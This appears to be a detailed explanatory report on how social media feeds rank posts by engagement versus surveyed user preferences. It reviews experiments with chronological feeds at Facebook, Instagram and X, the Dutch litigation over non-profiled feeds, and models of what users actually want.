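# Ranking by surveyed value and cross-group agreement instead of engagement

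## How engagement ranking works and where a survey answer enters it

A social media feed is a list of posts that a ranking system has ordered for one user. On most large platforms, the order depends mainly on predictions of whether that user will click, like, comment on, share or keep watching each post. The industry calls these actions engagement. Critics object that what people click on is a poor guide to what they value, and several companies have tried to use other information, such as survey answers, measures of well-being, the time of posting, approval from people who usually disagree with one another, or rules that users choose. Developers of AI assistants face a related choice when they decide whether to train a model on users' thumbs-up ratings.

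Much of what outsiders know about the engineering comes from a one-day workshop of 18 people from seven major platforms, three universities and an institute, with former employees of an eighth platform also present. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the discussion. (Cunningham lists a 2025 journal version, *Ranking by Engagement and Non-Engagement Signals*, published by the New York Academy of Sciences.) The paper is valuable because its authors include people who have run these systems. However, many of its claims rest on what an unnamed platform reported at the workshop, and the authors state at the outset that they see unrealized potential in non-engagement signals.

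### From candidate posts to an ordered list

Facebook's owner, Meta, has published a description of how Facebook's Feed orders posts from a user's friends, Pages and Groups. The system first gathers every new post the user could see, except those flagged for breaking the site's rules. It uses thousands of signals about each post, including how often the user interacts with the friend who posted it and how long the user tends to look at photos. More than 100 prediction models turn these signals into estimates about the user and the post. The system combines the estimates into one relevance score per post and sorts the posts by score, adjusting the order so that the same Page does not appear several times in a row. It then adds recommended posts from accounts the user isn't connected to, and finally advertisements.

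The combining step has a simple core, which engineers call a value model:

score = w₁ × p(like) + w₂ × p(comment) + w₃ × p(share) + …

Each p is the estimated probability that this user takes that action on this post, and each w is a weight the company sets. Weights can be negative. Facebook, for example, uses predicted hides, reports and angry reactions to push a post down. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms and adjustments for context, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but the weighted sum is enough to explain how a new signal is added.

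Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5. If a user has a 0.10 chance of liking post A and a 0.04 chance of commenting on it, the post scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.30. Post B has a 0.12 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, so it scores 0.12 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.17. The user sees A first, even though they are more likely to like B. The score is the same whether the predicted comment is a thank-you or an insult.

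### What else can go into the sum

Engagement, in the workshop's usage, is any action a user takes on an item, including continuous ones such as time spent watching. A quality metric, such as a spam, toxicity or clickbait score, describes the item itself and doesn't depend on who is viewing it. Some of these scores come from paid raters, and others come from classifiers trained on human labels or hand-written rules. User controls are the buttons and settings people use to change what they will see later, such as "see less like this", a muted word or a blocked account. A like is not a user control, because other users can see it and its main purpose is social.

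Surveys are the usual way to measure stated preference, which is what users say they want when asked. An item-level survey asks about one post or video, as in Facebook's "Is this post worth your time?" A user-level survey asks about a person's general experience or attitudes, such as whether they encountered bullying in the past week or how satisfied they are with the app. Only item-level surveys can supply a term in the ranking formula, because a user-level answer isn't about a particular post and so can't rank one post above another.

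Surveys are useful because users' actions are ambiguous. *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023), written partly by Instagram policy staff, gives the example of a user who reacts to a post only to let somebody know they have seen it. Engagement data are also lopsided, because a small fraction of users commonly produces most of the clicks and comments, and anyone who wants a post to spread can manufacture more of them. Surveying a random sample of users avoids both problems, but almost every pairing of a user and a post is left without an answer.

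User controls can't replace surveys, because few people use them. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) treats the choices users make through settings as the most robust evidence of what they want in the long run, but acknowledges that only a fraction of users make any. Most platforms at the workshop put that fraction in single percentage points, not counting following accounts. The institute therefore falls back on what platforms already do, which is to survey some users and predict how the rest would answer.

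### Turning a few answers into a term for everyone

*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the procedure in more detail than companies usually give. At randomly chosen moments, the researchers placed a question over the screen directly after a recommended video, whether the user had watched or skipped it. Including skipped videos matters because a model trained only on watched videos would learn nothing about the ones people scroll past. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers collected roughly 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each of three questions, in 18 countries.

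People who answer surveys differ from people who dismiss them, so the team then estimated how likely each user was to respond, based on traits such as age group, region, time on the platform and level of activity. They weighted the answers so that respondents matched the wider sample on those traits. This corrects for the measured traits but can leave bias from unmeasured ones such as patience, if patient people answer more often and also like longer videos.

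The company then trains a model to predict the survey answer from what it knows about the user, the item and the user's history with similar items, just as it trains other models to predict a like. The model can estimate the answer for every user and every post, including for the great majority of users, who never saw the question. The company adds this estimate to the ranking formula with its own weight. The Meta team added theirs in the last of several ranking stages.

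If the model estimates a 0.40 chance that the user would say post A was worth seeing and a 0.70 chance for post B, the survey weight determines which post ranks higher.

| Survey weight | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.17 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.31 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | B |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | B |

B trails by 0.13 on engagement and leads by 0.30 on the survey, so it overtakes A once the survey weight exceeds 0.13 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.43. Below that, the company can truthfully say it uses surveys in ranking even though they don't change the order of these two posts. The threshold also depends on the other weights. If the value of a comment doubles to 10, A leads by 0.28 on engagement and the required survey weight rises to about 0.93. A survey weight of 0.5, which was enough to put B ahead before the change, is then too low.

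The example overstates the survey's influence, because real models rarely separate two posts so sharply. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlate at around 0.2 with people's answers, with better results in certain cases. At a correlation of 0.2, the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. If the model is well calibrated, its estimates must then stay close to the average. For a yes-or-no question that about half of people answer yes, their standard deviation is only about 0.1. Two posts picked at random would differ by about 0.1 instead of 0.3, and B would need a survey weight of 1.3 to make up the same deficit. A weak model therefore needs a heavy weight to have any effect, but that weight also magnifies its errors.

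Those errors vary by subject and by user. Several platforms found that the same model performed better on some subjects than on others (they contrasted cats with politics) and better for some users, so they might have to collect extra answers where it performed badly. Arcamona and colleagues describe the difficulty as deciding who resembles the respondents. Two people may share a city or a hobby, and the company has to work out whether that similarity is relevant to what they want to see.

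Survey wording causes problems before any modelling starts. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and an answer that nearly everyone gives doesn't help rank items. YouTube once used a mostly positive scale, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", to spread out the top answers.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used item-level surveys to train predictive models. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, looking at the wider field, called the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". These findings are compatible because the workshop drew large companies, which can gather enough survey answers and were willing to send staff to discuss the subject.

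### Four levels at which a company can maximize something

A survey term in the ranking formula may still have little influence on what the company does next. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things that "the platform maximizes engagement" can mean. The last column below applies these distinctions to a survey.

| Level | What it governs | Typical measures | What adopting a survey would involve |
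|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking formula | The order of one user's posts | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | Adding the predicted answer with a weight |
| Launch test | Whether a change ships, after an experiment of one to two weeks | Change in clicks, impressions, quality | Turning down changes that worsen the answers |
| Team goal | A team's success over 6 to 12 months, measured against a holdout | Change in impressions, daily users, quality | Judging the team by the answers |
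| Company goal | What the whole company or a team aims at | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts | Tracking the answers beside daily users |

A holdout is a random group of users whom the company keeps on an older or reduced version of the system so that it can measure the combined effect of many changes.

A signal can be used at one level and missing from the others. Suppose a team adds a survey term to the formula but still bases launch decisions on clicks and impressions. Any later experiment that cuts the survey weight in favour of comments will probably produce more comments, pass its test and ship. After a few rounds the survey term is still in the formula but has little effect. Conversely, user-level surveys can only be used at the upper three levels, where their results are noisy, whereas clicks are plentiful enough to give a clear result in two weeks.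 Two platforms used satisfaction surveys to judge launches or long-term progress, and participants agreed that most ranking changes affect the answers too little to detect. For broad outcomes like well-being or polarization, the typical effect is under 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the usual rules of thumb, a test needs about 6,300 answers in each group to detect an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01.

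### Engagement as a stand-in for retention

Companies mostly want engagement as a means to retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. They track retention as daily or monthly active users, and it is closer to what advertising revenue depends on. But retention is a poor ranking signal, because whether a user opens the app tomorrow is a single outcome, and credit for it has to be divided among the hundreds of posts they scrolled through today. Likes and clicks are easier to use because they arrive within seconds and each is attached to a post.

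Evidence supports the substitution. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of engagement ranking, because the other users' feeds were ranked by the full production formula, including all its quality terms.

Nobody has settled which engagements matter for retention, or by how much. Finding the best weights by experiment would take many large, long tests, so in practice a company tries only a small share of the possible weights. Estimates from existing usage data are more precise, but they mix up the effect of a post with the kind of person who sees it. The workshop's rule of thumb was that engagements matter more when they show effort or intent, so a long comment predicts more than a short one, and bookmarking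 a post or following its author is worth more than a passing reaction.

Engagement and retention diverge most clearly over quality. Many participants had found that the posts with the highest predicted engagement tended to score worse on quality metrics. The paper points out that selection could produce this pattern. If a feed admits posts that are either very engaging or very good, the two traits will look negatively correlated among the posts users see, even if they are unrelated in the full pool. Participants still thought the evidence was strong enough, and there is a plausible mechanism. Users click on a headline before they read the story, so a misleading headline still gets the click, and any disappointment shows up later, if at all, as fewer visits.

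Facebook has measured something close to this. It removed many of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users, known internally as the "minimal integrity holdout". The largest effects came from switching off the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by around 0.4%. After two years they were less active overall than users who had kept the quality terms. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a leaked company document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and they don't report the size of the later decline. Because the holdout removed many terms at once, it also can't show how much each one contributed. Still, in an ordinary launch test of one or two weeks, removing the clickbait penalties would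 very likely have counted as an improvement.

YouTube saw the same pattern in reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. A YouTube executive reported these results, and companies have more reason to describe the quality measures that worked than the ones that did not.

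It is less clear whether stated preference behaves like quality in this respect. Survey answers about individual items usually correlate with quality metrics, partly because platforms tried different wordings until they found questions that produced this correlation. A reader can also sincerely call a false story informative. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but some of their other surveys did not, and the result depended on the wording and on whether they counted views or sessions. According to the 2024 workshop paper, no clear public evidence on the point was known at the time. Bakhshi and colleagues have since published a live test of a survey model built for this purpose, but it ran for 14 days, which may be too short. When Facebook tested a feed without clickbait penalties, the change still looked like a success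 after 28 days.

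## Chronological feed experiments at Facebook, Instagram and X

The simplest alternative to a value model is to show posts newest first. Instagram and Twitter moved to ranking by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit followed in 2021. Critics often ask companies to return to chronological order, and researchers have tested this several times on real users.

### Effects on use

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher turned off almost all feed ranking for 0.05% of users. The internal report later leaked, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* summarizes the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's account of it. These users hid 50% more posts. They saw more posts from Groups, and twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. They also scrolled longer looking for something interesting and saw more advertisements as they did,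 which raised Facebook's revenue.

Cunningham, the workshop paper's first author, reports that engagement in the same test fell by about 20% on Facebook's internal measure. Time spent was down 3% after ten days and was still falling when the researcher posted the analysis. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people scrolled for longer. Both could be true if users scrolled more but spent less time on comments, videos or other parts of Facebook, though neither account breaks down the time by activity. The extra revenue may not have lasted, because people who keep cutting their time on a site eventually see fewer ads.

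Twitter ran a much longer test. When it introduced its ranked timeline, it left 1% of users on a chronological feed. According to a 2022 paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, these users had about 38% fewer impressions a day (each showing of a post counts as one impression). Users needing time to adjust can't explain a gap that exists years after the split. The share of posts that Twitter classed as "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher in the chronological group, but since these users saw far fewer posts overall, they would still have seen about a third fewer abusive ones.

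The largest published test ran around the 2020 US presidential election. Academics led by Andrew Guess, working with Meta, put randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users on a reverse-chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, and published the results in *Science* in 2023. Time spent fell by an average of about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the three months. The Facebook drop was far larger than the 3% in the ten-day test of 2018, which suggests that a ten-day test misses most of the loss, although Facebook's ranking had also changed between the two tests.

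These results on time spent don't show how many people would leave, and neither Facebook's 2018 analysis nor the 2020 study reported daily active users. Cunningham summarizes such experiments as finding that engagement ranking raises daily active users by 1% to 9% in the long term, and time spent by at least 10%. Most people on a chronological feed therefore keep coming back but do less on each visit.

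### Political content and attitudes in the 2020 study

The chronological feed raised the political share of impressions on Facebook by 15% and the share from sources the researchers classed as untrustworthy by 70%. On Instagram, the increases were 5% and 20%. The 70% is relative to the comparison group, for whom untrustworthy sources supplied about 3% of what they saw on Facebook.

In the 2018 test, chronological order had the opposite effect, reducing impressions of political posts by 15%. The results probably differ because the ranked feed had changed. Cunningham (2023) notes in a commentary on the election experiments that Facebook had already sharply reduced the amount of partisan material in circulation by the 2020 election. A chronological feed can therefore contain more or less politics than a ranked one, depending on how the company ranks political posts at the time.

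In surveys during the experiment, the researchers asked participants, among other things, how warmly they felt toward each party on a scale from 0 to 100. Affective polarization is the gap between a person's feelings about their own side and about the other. The chronological feed changed it by less than 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03. The researchers also found no significant effect on polarization over issues, people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, or whether they said they had voted.

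Whether 0.03 standard deviations is small depends on the comparison. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or just under 0.03 a year. The average participant answered after only about six weeks on the new feed, and the study might have missed an effect even if the feed had undone a full year of the national rise in that time.

Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect, because they change one person's feed for a few weeks and leave everyone else's alone. He still doubts that social media caused most of the increase in American polarization. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent rise.

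The extra untrustworthy content may have had little effect on beliefs. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a later study from the same collaboration, in which removing such content from people's feeds did not measurably change their beliefs.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Meta changed the ranked feed during the 2020 study by introducing 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these measures. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this could mislead readers into thinking that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

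To estimate the measures' effect, they used a Facebook dataset of shared links to track views of news from more than a thousand outlets, which an independent organization had rated for factual reporting. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was around 24% lower than in the rest of the year they examined. Guess and colleagues had found this share to be 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the chronological one, which is the same difference as the 70% increase, but measured relative to the chronological feed.

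By a rough calculation, the criticism shrinks the 2020 finding considerably but doesn't reverse it. If the emergency measures cut the untrustworthy share by 24% for the whole experiment, the ranked feed without them would still have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The period of lower exposure overlapped with only a little over half of the experiment, so the remaining gap would be larger. However, Guess and colleagues counted all posts from accounts with two or more reports against them, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to low-rated outlets, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A surge of election falsehoods may also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

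Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different if they had used another ranking system as the comparison. Their critics consider this insufficient, because the comparison changed partway through. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* recounts that newspapers reported on the emergency plans in October 2020. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did, so nobody outside Meta can adjust the results for them.

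This objection applies less to the finding on attitudes. The average participant answered about six weeks into the experiment, around 8 November, after only a few days of post-election ranking.

Meta later withdrew the measures. According to some Facebook employees, it did so to protect growth.

### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

The 2020 study was also limited because its participants had used a ranked feed for years, so it could only show what happens when a company removes ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and removing ranking, without the company's cooperation. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between "For you", a ranked feed that includes posts from accounts they don't follow, and "Following", a chronological feed of the accounts they do. The researchers could therefore pay people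 to use one or the other.

The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. In the final sample of 4,965 people, 3,759 (about 76%) had started on the ranked feed, which was the default, and 1,206 (about 24%) had started on the chronological feed, which they had chosen. Some people in each group had to switch feeds, and the others stayed on the one they had. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

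The table gives the effect of switching, in standard deviations, compared with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Outcome | Chronological to ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
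| All attitudes on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Every effect in the middle column except the last is statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. The change came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

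Three times as many people had started on the ranked feed, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of an effect in the other direction. The researchers looked for an explanation in the feeds' content and in whom people followed. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one. Liberal posts barely differed, at 33% and 32%. Posts from news organizations made up 11% of the ranked feed and 27% of the chronological one, while political activists and entertainment accounts had a larger share of the ranked feed.

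People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, which also changed what appeared in their chronological feeds. After seven weeks, those chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. When the researchers moved users from the ranked feed to the chronological one, the users kept following the accounts they had found through the ranking, and their political views did not change.

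If this is right, it would also help explain the 2020 result. Facebook users who lost the ranked feed in September of that year kept the friends, pages and groups they had added while using it, so the test could have found no effect on attitudes even if years of ranking had influenced them.

The asymmetry may instead arise because people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently to ranked content. They were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such traits, but they accept that they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control. Many of these users had probably used the ranked feed before, since it was the default and they had to opt out of it. For them, the experiment measured the effect of returning to a ranked feed whose algorithm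 may have changed since they left.

The null result on affective polarization matches the 2020 study and held in both directions. X's ranking changed opinions on current issues without making people colder toward the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, although other researchers have since shifted them slightly by re-ranking feeds using their own rules. The results cover only one platform during one summer. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling anyone, a problem Bagchi and colleagues identified at Facebook.

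### What the tests leave out

The chronological feeds had a larger share of abusive or untrustworthy posts, possibly because they lacked the quality penalties that the ranked feeds combined with engagement predictions. This difference doesn't show that predicting clicks and comments improves quality.

The chronological feeds were usually not purely chronological. In 2018 Facebook kept its integrity and variety rules and still moved old posts up when someone commented on them. On X, only the ranked feed added posts from accounts that users didn't follow, so Gauthier and colleagues can't say how much of the effect comes from the sorting and how much from the additional accounts.

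The experiments also change only the participants' feeds, so someone moved to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for a ranked audience. If a platform switched everyone, accounts could gain attention by posting more often, and provoking comments would no longer move a post up the feed. The resulting changes in what people post could make a chronological feed much better or much worse than the experiments suggest, and a test on 1% of users can't detect them.

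The experiments can also miss effects on users' friends. A user on a chronological feed who comments less gives their friends fewer reasons to return, but those friends are in the comparison group or outside the experiment. Cunningham concludes that dropping engagement ranking hurts a platform more than the experiments measure. They may also understate effects on attitudes, since people pick up opinions from friends whose feeds haven't changed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a trial of other ranking rules, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) expect a platform-wide change to affect polarization more than their own experiment did, partly because creators would adapt.

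### Chronological feeds as an option and a legal duty

After these tests, all three platforms kept chronological order as an option, with a ranked feed as the default. On X it had its own tab in 2023, and 24% of participants used it. That is high compared with the single-digit rates typical of optional controls, though the sample consisted of active users. Meta's versions were harder to find. According to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*, the option was behind the logo at the top of the app on Instagram and in a separate menu on Facebook.

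The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to offer a version of each recommendation system that is not based on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict what somebody will like. A chronological feed of followed accounts is the obvious way to comply, but the law doesn't require time order. A list of the posts most popular across all users could in principle qualify too.

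The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in 2025 over how it offered this choice. Users could select an unprofiled feed, but the apps returned them to the profiled one. In a preliminary ruling on 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the unprofiled option directly and easily accessible for the home page, Reels (short videos) and comments, and to keep users' choice when they moved around the app or reopened it (DLA Piper, 2025). The court found Meta in breach of Article 27 of the act, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

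The second order probably matters more in practice. If a setting resets every time the app closes, users have to keep rejecting the default, and most will eventually give up. DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026) calls this choice fatigue.

Bits of Freedom wanted the change in place before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025. Meta appealed, and a separate judgment suspended enforcement, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026). Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* reports that Dutch users of both apps have been able to switch permanently since 1 January 2026.

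On the day of the appeal hearing that month, Meta withdrew almost all of its objections. A Bits of Freedom spokesperson, quoted in Welingelichte Kringen's *Meta trekt tijdlijn-bezwaren in, aanpassingen mogelijk blijvend*, said the company no longer disputed that it had to offer alternative feeds and remember users' choices. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the orders. It also raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million, MLex reported in *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026).

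Both rulings came from fast-track proceedings, and Meta said in March that it would contest the matter in a full trial, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, although the act applies across the EU and Bits of Freedom wants the same result everywhere. In late August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's", 2026) described months of using Meta's apps to check whether the company was following the orders.

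A different area of EU law may give companies another reason to offer such feeds. Earlier in 2026 the EU's highest court set out a test for when a platform is liable for content that its algorithms distribute. A German court has since named Bluesky and Mastodon, two smaller networks, as examples of services that could keep their legal protection as mere hosts. In *The Algorithm, Apparently Chronological*, Hof (2026) argues that the court misunderstood how Bluesky's feeds work but considers its reasoning about user control useful to such networks.

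## What Twitter users said they wanted compared with what the feed showed

Turning off a feed's ranking shows how much less people use the feed, but not which posts they would have picked for themselves. To learn that, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in February 2023, a few months before Twitter became X. Their paper, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), compared the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for each person with the newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. *PNAS Nexus* published the peer-reviewed version in 2025.

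### How the audit worked

The researchers recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. They could take part up to four times between 11 and 27 February, and together they completed 1,730 surveys.

Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the top of their ranked timeline while covering the page so they couldn't read it. At the same time, the researchers requested the participant's chronological timeline from Twitter. They kept the first ten tweets from each timeline, excluding ads. On average, about two of the ten appeared in both, so a typical participant judged 17 or 18 different tweets, mixed in random order.

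For every tweet, participants rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how strongly the tweet made them feel each emotion. If they considered the tweet political, they also placed it on a scale from far left to far right and said whether it attacked the opposing side and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and on the right. Finally, they answered "Yes", "No" or "Indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

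### Anger, hostility and what users wanted

On a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), tweet authors' anger averaged 0.35 in the chronological timeline and 0.55 in the ranked one. For political tweets, the averages were 1.13 and 1.44. The share of tweets attacking the opposing side was 8.5% in the chronological timeline and 11.6% in the ranked one. The pattern was much the same when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets instead.

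Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets. They must therefore have wanted the ranked non-political tweets more. The mismatch between engagement ranking and what people wanted was mainly in political tweets.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "Yes", 0 for "Indifferent" and −1 for "No", then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. They had preregistered the main comparison, but this analysis was exploratory. The table shows how the engagement and stated-preference timelines differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

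| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' anger, all tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Authors' anger, political tweets | +0.75 | +0.21 |
| Authors' sadness, all tweets | +0.22 | +0.07 |
| Authors' sadness, political tweets | +0.31 | +0.17 |
| Readers' anger, all tweets | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Readers' anger, political tweets | +0.38 | +0.14 |
| Readers' happiness, all tweets | +0.12 | +0.44 |
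| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | +0.05 |
| Readers' feelings toward their own side | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Readers' feelings toward the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all | +0.06 | +1.11 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political | −0.18 | +0.79 |

The stated-preference timeline was much calmer than the engagement timeline, but still slightly angrier and more partisan than the chronological one. The large gains in the last two rows follow from the method, because the researchers selected tweets using the same survey answer that those rows measure.

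The comparison also overstates the survey's effect. Only about half the pool came from the engagement timeline, so ten tweets drawn at random from the pool would have been calmer than that timeline. By a rough calculation, a random draw would have scored about 0.24 on authors' anger, halfway between the two original timelines. Roughly two-thirds of the drop from 0.47 to 0.11 therefore comes from mixing the timelines, and a third from users' answers. On feelings toward the other side, a random draw would have scored about −0.09, so the answers didn't help at all.

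### Less hostility, but only toward the reader's own side

The stated-preference timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the side the reader opposed. Of the three timelines, it had the highest share of political tweets from the reader's own side. Participants disliked hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side. Attacks on that side became rarer in the stated-preference timeline, while attacks on the other side made up 33% of political tweets, compared with 34% in the engagement timeline.

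Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. People may favor their own political side more deliberately than their own race or religion, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove the preference.

The researchers then tried a variant that took half a point off any tweet attacking the opposing side. A hostile tweet that the user wanted scored 0.5, still above any tweet they were indifferent to. The penalty therefore only reordered tweets that the user had given the same survey answer, and users got as many tweets they wanted as before. Attacks on the user's opponents fell to 17% of political tweets. Tweet authors' anger and partisanship both dropped below their levels in the chronological feed, and the extra exposure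 to the user's own side disappeared.

Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets did not reduce satisfaction, because users had answered "Yes" to at least half of the tweets, so many were tied. A platform would use predicted answers, which are probabilities and are rarely equal. It would have to decide how much predicted satisfaction to give up for less hostility, which again means choosing weights.

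### When more consumption means more value

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people can engage with posts they don't want even if a company cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees an empty bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away, although refilling the salad would have been fine.

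In their model, each user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and the authors treat its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens during a visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing during that time.
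- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. The authors call this "moreishness".

At first the user gains v − W per item, until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user would then like to leave, but keeps going until an item fails to hook system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes time worth W. The totals are:

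average items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user doesn't visit at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results are:

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds system 2's interest for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
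| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tracks only visit length would count the second and fourth rows as almost equally successful, though the user gains 20 in one and 1 in the other. If it kept making its content more moreish, visits would keep getting longer until the user suddenly quit. Facebook saw a similar reversal in its test without clickbait penalties.

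Moreish content can be good for the user, because a post that hooks system 1 may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and the other numbers stay the same. The user then does best at a p of about 0.68, viewing about 12 items per visit for a net value of nearly 15, compared with 10 if there were no moreish content. A company maximizing the length of visits would raise p to about 0.95, where the user views nearly 30 items and gains nothing. Engagement is a good guide to the user's interests only up to a point, and the company can't tell where that point is from the length of visits alone.

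The Twitter audit doesn't test this model directly, because nobody recorded what participants clicked or how long they read. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing it in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024, they collected the X feeds of 715 Americans and used a language model to identify the values posts expressed, such as tradition, caring or security. They compared these with the values each person claimed to hold.

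The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the values that X's ranking promoted correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15). The correlation was much more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Users' likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue, and Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies could therefore explain why the feed didn't match what users said they wanted, although they made up only 6.8% of the 961 recorded actions, or about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues accept that this explanation still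 needs a causal test.

### Young adults who curated a news feed

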